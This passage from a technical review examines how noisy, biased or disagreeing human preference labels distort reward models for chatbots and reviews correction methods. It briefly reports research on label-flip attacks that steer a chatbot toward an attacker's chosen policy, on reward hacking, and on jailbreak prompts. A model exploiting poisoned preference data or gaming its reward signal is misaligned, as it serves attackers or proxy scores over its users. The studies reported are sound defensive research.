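Rushed people also fell back on answers that had often been right before, or on simple ones such as all black, rather than answering completely at random as the softmax rule predicts for a very low β. A model that included these habits fitted better than the plain softmax rule, with an average error of 0.035 bits compared with 0.050. Some improvement was likely anyway, because Ortega and Stocker estimated the habits from the same data. If hurried annotators also fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer response, lowering β will not fully correct for it.

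People's choices also change as they find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyzes what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who knows only that the person's choices become nearly optimal in the long run can identify the best option, but not how much better it is than the others.

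If the person instead chooses by the softmax rule, and their estimates of the utilities gradually become accurate, the observer can also learn how large the differences in utility are. It only has to match the share of all choices so far that went to each option, because the early mistakes matter less and less. This assumes the person's β stays constant while they learn.

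## How much do wrong labels harm reward models for language models?

Researchers who study noise in chatbot training usually reverse a random share of the labels in a preference dataset, train a reward model on the result and measure how much worse it performs. They rarely simulate people with a particular β. People don't make mistakes completely at random, so experiments with random reversals can misstate the harm that human noise does.

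### Random flips and human slips

Suppose a share p of people choose A over B, and some fault then reverses each recorded choice with probability ε. The same reasoning as for noisy test labels gives

recorded share of A = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If ε is below one half, the more popular option keeps its majority, but its share of the labels cannot exceed 1 − ε. At ε = 0.25, an option that everyone prefers gets only 75% of the labels, and a model that fits this share scores the two options 1.1 apart.

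Noisy-rational people make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The table compares the two kinds of noise on one close pair and one easy pair. With either kind of noise, 25% of all labels are wrong.

| | Close pair (gap 0.2) | Easy pair (gap 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, noisy-rational choice at β = 1 | 45% | 5% |
| Score difference that fits them | 0.2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels, random flips of perfect choices | 25% | 25% |
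| Score difference that fits them | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A score model trained on the noisy-rational choices recovers both gaps. One trained on the random flips learns which option is better in each pair but not by how much. Someone who always took the option labeled as better would also lose more utility with the random flips, 0.40 per choice compared with 0.12 for the noisy-rational labels.

Random flips can even reverse a ranking when the model compares two options only through a chain of others. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0, people have a β of 1, and 25% of labels flip. People compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, but never A with B. The fitted differences for these pairs are 1.10, 1.05 and 1.08. The model therefore places A 1.10 above D and B 2.13 above D, which wrongly ranks B over A. Without the flips, the differences would be 10, 4 and 5, and the ranking would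 be right.

There is some evidence that flipped labels do more damage when pairs are easy to judge. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed labels in two datasets and found that accuracy fell faster in the one whose preferred and rejected responses differed more.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) seems to show the opposite, but it is weak evidence about ordinary slips. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models learned, while reversing the easy ones left it largely intact. However, noisy-rational people get a close pair wrong at most half the time, which at worst makes its labels uninformative. Wu reversed every close pair, so those labels were consistently wrong. It is unclear why reversing the easy pairs did so little harm.

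### How many labels are wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, are noisy. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one. The estimate therefore measures how often a model disagrees with the annotators, and the model may be wrong. The paper gives few details about that model.

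The count of 321,600 samples is also exactly twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. This suggests the researchers split each pair and labeled one response good and the other bad. If both responses are excellent and the annotator correctly picks the slightly better one, the other would be labeled bad, and Cleanlab may flag it although nobody made a mistake.

The same method flagged 47.77% of SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. SHP's flagged share more likely reflects how hard it is to predict a label from one response at a time than how many labels are wrong, because a dataset with 48% of its labels flipped at random would be almost useless for training.

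Agreement between people gives a different estimate. Wu notes that the researchers behind HH-RLHF agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If every pair has a right answer, and both groups make independent mistakes at the same rate, 37% disagreement implies that each group is wrong about 25% of the time. The error rate would be lower if some of the disagreement came from real differences in taste. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

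Some wrong labels come from bugs rather than from anyone's judgment. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of responses rated by AI. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug by inspecting the data months after the dataset's release.

Existing errors also complicate experiments that deliberately flip labels. If 25% of the labels are already wrong, the "0% noise" run has 25% wrong labels, and a run that flips a random 20% has 35%, because some of the flips correct existing errors.

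### What happens when researchers flip labels

Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels reversed, using DeBERTa, a network with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed. The test labels were also noisy, which makes accuracy differences look smaller, as an earlier section explained.

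The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses fell much faster. It halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Wu sees this as damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. But part of the drop is only a change of scale. Under the flip formula, a model that fits the recorded shares exactly would halve a score difference of 3 at a flip rate of 15%, and a very small difference at 25%, without changing which response scores higher in either pair.

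The flips also made the models rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 at a 50% flip rate, where the labels are pure noise.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 84.3% with no added noise, 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, and 53.2% with 100%. A random label on a pair is right about half the time, so making 50% of the labels random is roughly the same as reversing 25%. The conversion is not exact here because the labels also recorded how strong each preference was.

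Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, reversed 25% of the labels in Unified-Feedback, a mixed collection of preference data. Their method, BNRM, builds each score from many hidden factors and pushes most of them towards zero, so that the model relies less on accidental patterns. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2B-it, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs:

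| Method | Held-out pairs, original labels | Held-out pairs, 25% flips | RewardBench, original labels | RewardBench, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% | 65.8% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered the ordinary model's score by about three points on each test. BNRM scored higher at both noise levels, but its score fell about as much as the ordinary model's on held-out pairs and more on RewardBench. Its advantage in this table therefore comes from being a better reward model in general, not from resisting noise.

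The results were different with the newer Gemma-2-2B-it. On RewardBench, the ordinary model's score fell from 75.7% to 67.5%, while BNRM's rose from 79.7% to 80.6%. Duan and colleagues report these scores without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two language models is due to chance.

### Corrections and what they assume

**Label smoothing** replaces a single target with a fixed distribution, such as 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the other. On average, this has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the labels, because it moves every recorded share closer to one half, so it does not correct for a 10% flip rate. It does stop a single label from pushing two scores more than 2.2 apart, which makes the model less likely to memorize mistakes.

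**Forward correction**, a method from 2017, does not change the labels. It applies the flip formula to the model's predicted probability, then compares the result with the label. If ε is right and there is enough data, the model learns the share of choices before the flips. The safeguard in the previous section, which assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, is forward correction with an ε of 0.05.

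#### The unbiased loss

Robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization for noisy labels, changes the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss when the label is A, and L(B) the loss when it is B. We want corrected losses C(A) and C(B) whose average over the possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the label is A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. If the person chose B, these probabilities swap. This gives two conditions:

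(1 − ε) C(A) + ε C(B) = L(A)

ε C(A) + (1 − ε) C(B) = L(B)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. C(B) cancels, and the left side becomes ((1 − ε)² − ε²) C(A), which simplifies to (1 − 2ε) C(A). So

C(A) = [(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

C(B) is the same with A and B exchanged.

The correction makes the training signal noisier. The two possible slopes of the loss, normally 1 apart, become 1/(1 − 2ε) apart, where ε is the flip rate, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2ε)². That factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 4 at 25%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero, and the labels carry no information.

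The corrected loss also has no lower limit. When the label is A, the formula subtracts L(B), which grows without bound as the model becomes certain of A. A network that can memorize its labels can therefore keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores further apart, even more easily than with the ordinary loss.

This correction also fails if the mistakes are not random flips. For example, 25% of the noisy-rational labels in the first table are wrong, but correcting them with ε = 0.25 doubles the close pair's score difference from 0.2 to 0.4. On the easy pair, people picked the better option 95% of the time, but the flip formula allows at most 75%, so the correction drives the score difference towards infinity. The ordinary loss would have recovered both score differences. Developers should therefore not simply use annotators' average error rate as ε.

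The correction also does not protect against deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who flip a few carefully chosen labels to steer a chatbot towards a policy they want. The paper proposes versions of DPO that guard against a limited number of flips, whichever labels are flipped.

#### Filtering

Another approach is to discard suspicious labels. Co-teaching, from 2018, trains two networks at once, and each selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. SelectiveRM, the method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the share that fits worst. It sets that share to the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

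Filtering assumes that wrong labels stand out from the labels of similar examples. If people are noisy-rational, it also removes information, because how often they choose the worse response depends on the difference in score between the two responses. Removing half of these mistakes adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to every score difference the reward model learns, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 0.89 and a difference of 3 becomes 3.69.

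#### A small clean set

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can get correct labels for a small part of the data, for example from experts. For each response, the method estimates the probability of a bad label if the response is good, and of a good label if it is bad. It adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses, then trains the reward model with the unbiased loss.

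They tested the method on binary labels for single responses, not on pairs. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a flip probability that varied from response to response. The scores below are R² on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
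| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The older methods helped only slightly. CleanRM did best, but it lost most of its advantage when it used the same flip rate for every response. Replacing its unbiased loss with forward correction lowered R² less, to 0.232, 0.444 and 0.735. So when noise varies across the data, estimating where the errors are seems to matter more than having the right loss formula.

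This test suited CleanRM, because the noise was the kind it was designed for and most of the methods it was compared with had no clean labels. The best of those that did use clean labels came closer to CleanRM, with 0.291, 0.470 and 0.771. There is also no result for a model trained entirely on clean labels, so we can't tell how much of the harm from wrong labels any method removed.

The damage may be larger here than for a reward model trained for one or two passes through its data, because training could last up to 600 passes, although it stopped early when validation results no longer improved.

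The SelectiveRM paper used a similar setup with 20% of labels flipped. Filtering raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Can wrong labels help?

Random errors can sometimes keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report a possible case in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model with extra labels that recorded which of two preferences was stronger, and reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of these extra labels but left the preferences unchanged.

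One version of the method trained on many comparisons between weak preferences. Its accuracy on test pairs rose slightly with the noise, even at 50%, where the extra labels carry no information. The researchers think the noise kept it from overfitting to those comparisons. But the noise also lowered the model's win rate against an ordinary DPO model, and its scores reflected the strength of preferences less well. The other version, which paired preferences at random, became slightly less accurate as the noise increased.

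Chittepu and colleagues also tried noise that mostly affected preferences of similar strength. As this noise increased, the accuracy of the random-pairing version rose from 67.2% to 69.5%. The same version reached 71.1% without added noise in the main experiment, so the rise isn't clear evidence that the noise helped.

In the BNRM study, too, label smoothing scored higher on RewardBench with flipped labels than with the original ones, by 4.7 points, when it had 40,000 training pairs. With 400,000 pairs, it scored 3.8 points lower with flipped labels. Such reversals look more like variation between training runs than a real benefit of noise.

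### From the reward model to the chatbot

Pan and colleagues tested whether better reward models lead to safer chatbots by training two language models with rewards from six of their reward models. They measured safety on three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. For both language models and all three prompt sets, ranking the chatbots by safety gave the same order as ranking their reward models by R². With Qwen3-8B, CleanRM raised the safety score on HarmBench, one of the prompt sets, from 0.665 to 0.794.

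SelectiveRM's gains in its own paper were much smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B, its HarmBench score rose only from 0.727 to 0.745, although its R² improved almost as much as CleanRM's. The two papers used different noise and different language models, so the size of the benefit is hard to predict from the reward model alone. Duan and colleagues also trained chatbots with BNRM, but the version they used had not learned from flipped labels.

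Higher accuracy does not always produce a better chatbot. In the main experiment of Chittepu and colleagues, the version with 80.0% accuracy won 57.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the version with 71.1% accuracy won 62.4%. The more accurate version did better on weak preferences but worse on strong ones, where mistakes matter more.

Wu used the reward models for a simpler task, choosing the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the chosen responses were no better than random ones. Yet every reward model, including the one trained at 50%, gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The test probably overstates the harm somewhat,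 because it counts any departure from the judging model's preferences as a loss.

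## What is learned when people's errors are not random?

A score model learns to reproduce how often people choose each option, whatever their reasons. If people err systematically, the error ends up in the scores as though it were something they wanted. The same happens when groups persistently disagree, and when a choice depends on which other options are available.

### A bias that everyone shares

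Suppose response A is short and correct, and response B is longer but padded. Annotators would value A above B by 1 if they read carefully. But length impresses them, so they judge B as if it were worth 1.5 more than it is. B then seems better by 0.5, and a score model learns the following:

| β | Picks of A without the bias | Picks of A with the bias | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
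| 0.5 | 62% | 44% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 38% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.7% | −5 |

Raising β normally makes labels more accurate, but here it makes them less accurate and the model more confident in the wrong ranking. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this systematic bias, because the new labels tend to favor the same wrong ranking.

A preference predictor can avoid mistaking a bias for a preference if the simulated users it trains on have the same bias as real users. If simulated users overrate long responses in their answers but the labels record their true preferences, the predictor can learn to discount length. But if the simulated users follow the softmax rule and only the real ones overrate long responses, it will infer that real users like them.

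### Treating a bias as noise

In the simulations described earlier, Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed noisy-rational choice with a β of 10, whatever the person's actual bias. This wrong assumption harmed learning far more than any of the biases did when the learner modeled them correctly. The learner could even do worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior and kept its prior.

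One example is a short-sighted person on an icy grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person plans at most four steps ahead, notices only the bottom reward and heads for it. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational wrongly infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because a noisy-rational person would head for it only in that case.

A simplified version shows why learning can be worse than not learning. Suppose one reward is near and the other far away. One is worth 4 points and the other 1, and either arrangement is equally likely. A short-sighted person goes to the near reward in both cases, so the choice reveals nothing about which is larger. Here is what a learner infers from one such choice if it assumes a noisy-rational person who sees both rewards:

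| Assumed β | Probability that the near reward is larger | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.55 |
| 10 | practically 100% | 15 |

At a β of 0, the learner ignores the choice and keeps its prior, and every higher value makes the learner do worse. So the finding that learning can do worse than the prior partly reflects the high β that Chan and colleagues assumed. With a lower β, the learner would have done less badly.

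An imperfect model of the bias can still help the learner. In many of their simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and giving too little weight to later rewards, did better than one that treated the behavior as noise.

### Lowering β when bias seems likely

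Horter and colleagues try to reduce the influence of biased labels without modeling each bias. A language model reads the prompt, both responses and the annotator's pick, then estimates the probability that the pick reflects a cognitive bias. The method gives the label a β near 1 if this probability is low and near 0 if it is high.

They tested this on BRU, a set of 205 questions, and CogBias, a set of about 30,000. Both are designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they see. They paired a sound answer to each question with a biased one and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a chatbot.

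On CogBias, the chatbot gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training. These are the results afterwards for different mixtures of labels:

| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, β lowered for suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixed βs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and randomly assigned βs also failed at the 3:1 ratio, where about 1.7% of answers were sound. With any fixed β, the scores favor the answer of the 75% majority, and reinforcement learning then produces that answer almost every time. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed and random βs. It beat the untrained chatbot by 8.3 percentage points, but the difference was not significant because the test had only 21 questions.

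Suppose a question has three biased labels and one sound label. When the two answers' scores are equal, each label moves them apart in proportion to its β. The method therefore gives the sound answer the higher score only if the sound label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. With five biased labels for each sound one, it must be more than five times as large.

This β is better understood as a weight on the label than as a description of how people choose, because the resulting probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Suppose the sound answer scores 1 point higher than the biased one, and the method uses a β of 1 if the person picks the sound answer and 0.1 if they pick the biased one. The formula then gives the two picks probabilities of 73% and 48%.

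#### What if the detector shares the bias?

A language model trained on human writing may have the same biases as the annotators. It would then treat the biased labels as more reliable than the sound ones, which would strengthen the bias.

The detector for CogBias, a model with seven billion parameters, got some types of bias backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each type to find these cases and reverse the detector's scores for them. After this correction, it identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. But the correction required 580 labeled examples for 29 types of bias, and the developer had to know which type each question might trigger, which ordinary preference data don't include.

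Reversing the scores can't help when the detector does no better than chance. Performance improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues note that poor detection did not make performance worse, but only about 2% of answers were sound with a fixed β, so performance had little room to fall.

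They also added random noise to the detector's scores, which reduced its accuracy from 83% to 57%. On average, the changes in β still helped more on correctly judged pairs than they hurt on misjudged ones. But this test covered only the βs, not chatbots trained with them, and a shared bias would not behave like random noise.

A detector can also mistake a real preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated choices risks paternalism, but they defend the method for biases that psychologists have long studied.

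### Disagreement that looks like noise

Suppose 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. A score model learns that A is better by ln(60/40), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41. This looks like a weak preference for A that everyone shares, although nobody in the group has a weak preference. The two situations give the same data until someone changes β or repeats a question:

| | Everyone weakly prefers A | 60% always want A, 40% always want B |
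|---|---|---|
| Picks of A | 60% | 60% |
| Learned score difference | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Picks of A if β becomes ten times higher | 98% | 60% |
| Same answer when one person is asked twice | 52% | 100% |

More careful annotators would make a shared preference clearer, but they would not change a split between groups. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by asking each person the same question twice, which takes far fewer questions than estimating β for everyone.

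Asking people the same question twice can also help separate real disagreement from noise. Suppose 60% of answers favor A, and people repeat their own answer 82% of the time. If everyone slips at the same rate, that rate is 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The flip formula then implies that 62.5% of people really prefer A. Enough time must pass between the two answers that people don't just remember the first one. A shared bias would still go unnoticed, since people would repeat the same mistake.

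A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring response would give everyone A, so 40% of people would never get what they want. A preference predictor could serve both groups, because one reliable answer from a person shows which group they belong to.

#### Majorities and strong preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. In one example, a chatbot advises students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students.

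Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, and the other 20%, low-income students, gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 from the information, but a score model trained on noise-free choices scores it 1.39 below the alternative because four out of five users choose the alternative. If the low-income students gained only 2, everyone would make the same choices, but the average would be −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues, like Whitfill and Slocum, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

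They also prove that, when the data compare all pairs equally often, a score model ranks options by their Borda count. This is an option's average share of the picks against the other options. The Borda count can rank first an option that loses to another by majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third:

| Option | Picks against the other two options | Average |
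|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the model gives B the highest score. People who favor A also have a reason to lie. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Hidden context does not always change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores still rank options by average utility when the variation caused by hidden context is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them, as long as that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The college example violates the same-distribution condition, because opinions on the grant vary far more than opinions on most topics.

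As a remedy, they propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each response. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together. A low figure can therefore indicate that a dataset mixes two aims. But careless annotators would also lower it, so we can't tell disagreement from noise using the figure alone.

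The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses. An ordinary score model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. Ranking responses by a very pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each distribution, reduced this to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in another. It also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to about 66%. Without this ranking, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model.

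*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that a distribution for each option doesn't record who likes what. If half of all users love A and hate B, and the other half feel the opposite, both options have the same distribution. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) presents a method that predicts how the distribution changes with the situation, so that a planner can avoid risky decisions. In a simulated ride-sharing service, the average gap between expected and actual outcomes was up to 25 times smaller than with other cautious methods.

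### Choices that depend on the other options

Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. A travel agent then adds the same London trip without coffee, and 40% now choose London with coffee. The softmax rule can't produce this result, because adding an option always lowers the probability of each of the others. Psychologists call it a context effect when the odds between two options change with what else is available.

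De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference learning of latent decision utilities*, explain this example with a theory that does not assume people's tastes change. People have only a rough sense of how much they value each trip, but they can easily see that coffee is better than no coffee. This comparison makes London with coffee seem better than it otherwise would. Calculating the resulting choice probabilities exactly is impractical, so the researchers trained two neural networks to approximate the calculation.

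Other models learn context effects from data without a theory of their cause. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, extend the softmax rule to allow certain effects of the other available options. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) looks for effects linked to the options' features, and *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network designed to keep such effects interpretable.

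De Peuter and colleagues compared their model with the softmax rule and the 2020 model on four sets of human choices. They also tried a version that combined their model with the 2020 one. These are the total log losses on choices held back from training:

| Choices between | Softmax rule | 2020 model | De Peuter and colleagues | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
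| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

Two models can predict people's choices almost equally well and still infer very different utilities. The combined model reduced log loss by only 1% to 6% compared with the softmax rule. For the voting districts, where people chose the more compact of two shapes, the researchers also compared the inferred utilities with separate rankings of six sets of districts. The correlation was 0.16 for the softmax rule, 0.29 for the 2020 model and 0.62 for De Peuter and colleagues' own model.

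However, six sets is a small sample, and six independent results cannot give the reported p < 0.001. The test probably counted repeated runs on the same sets as separate results.

#### Longer lists of responses

The problem with near-copies from the first section can even reverse a learned ranking. Suppose 30% of people like concise answers and 70% like detailed ones. If they choose between one of each, the detailed answer scores 0.85 higher. If they choose among one concise answer and three similar detailed ones, the 70% split evenly and each detailed answer gets about 23% of the votes. The concise answer then scores 0.25 higher than each detailed one, although most people prefer detail.

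In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found this reversal when each question came with one answer from GPT-3.5, which tends to be concise, and three from GPT-4. The reward model could score GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of people preferred GPT-4's. The researchers say the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary training on pairs but makes other formats risky.

### Scores can depend on which pairs people compare

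Even when people compare only two responses at a time, the Bradley–Terry model's best-fitting scores can depend on how the developer samples the responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this happens whenever the model can't fit all the choice shares exactly.

The reason is that the best fit matches only each option's average share of picks against the options it meets in the data. It can be wrong about every individual pair. Take the earlier example in which 60% of people prefer A to B and to C, and everyone prefers B to C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the model correctly gives A an average of 60%, but it does so by predicting 42% against B and 78% against C. Changing the mix of comparisons changes the ranking:

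| Comparisons of A with B, for each comparison of the other pairs | Score of A minus score of B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 | B |
| 2 | 0 | Tie |
| 8 | 0.29 | A |

Nobody's preferences differ between the rows. If the Bradley–Terry model were right for all three pairs, the mix would not matter, given enough data.

Developers often collect new comparisons as a chatbot improves, so the responses people compare change. This can change the best-fitting scores for old responses even if people's tastes stay the same. Instead of scoring each response separately, Munos and colleagues train a model that takes two responses as input and predicts what share of people would prefer each. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, these predictions do not depend on how often each pair appears.

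They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy always produces A. If the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the policy produces each a third of the time. Such a cycle can occur even when every individual has a consistent ranking.

In a text summarization test, the best version beat an ordinary RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2. Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches are hard to compare fairly because they rely on different kinds of learned model. Their method also follows the majority regardless of how strongly people feel, so it would still leave out information about the Pell Grant.

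### The case for keeping the simple rule

Better models of human choice have their own drawbacks. De Peuter and colleagues' model handles only sets of a fixed size and needs many example sets to train its networks. The researchers attribute its weaker result on cars to having too few of these sets. They haven't applied the model to chatbot responses, which people must read and interpret before choosing. The softmax rule, by contrast, needs one score per response and works with any network.

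Choices alone can't always show whether a regular pattern reflects a bias or a preference. People who pick longer responses may be fooled by padding, or they may want more detail. A model that can attribute any pattern to bias might treat real preferences as errors. Distinguishing bias from preference takes additional evidence, such as what people choose after more time to think.

The simple rule also tolerates some errors. As the section on wrong noise levels described, fitting β removed most of the regret caused by one simulated bias, and under certain conditions, small errors in the choice rule cause only limited errors in the reward. But no positive β would correct the ranking in the length example.

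### Training people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can also keep the simple rule and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules, then compared short clips of driving.

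The most common model assumes that people prefer the clip that earns more points. Another assumes that they prefer the clip that shows better decisions. The two models can predict different choices when a vehicle collects coins while driving away from its destination. Without training, people tended to choose in ways that fit the second model better, so a learner that assumed the first would misinterpret their choices.

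The researchers tried to move people towards each model in several ways:

| Intervention | People per group | Choices closer to "more points"? | Choices closer to "better decisions"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

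Showing people the numbers is not possible in practice because it requires knowing the reward in advance. Teaching people is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people got tired from learning to calculate the quality of decisions and then learning a new game. The statistical tests compare individual answers, and most groups had only nine or ten people, so the p-values are probably too small.

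When people's choices fitted the assumed model more closely, the learned rewards were usually better, but not always. When people learned to count points in the original game, their choices fitted the points model better, yet the rewards learned from those choices performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from point totals alone.

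Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with unpredictable tunnels, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider the expected outcome of each clip, including where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

These interventions matter most for tasks with several steps, because the models make similar predictions about single chatbot responses. In the game, the researchers could check the learned rewards against the points they had taught people. With people's own preferences, it would be harder to tell whether training had changed only how they answered or also what they wanted.
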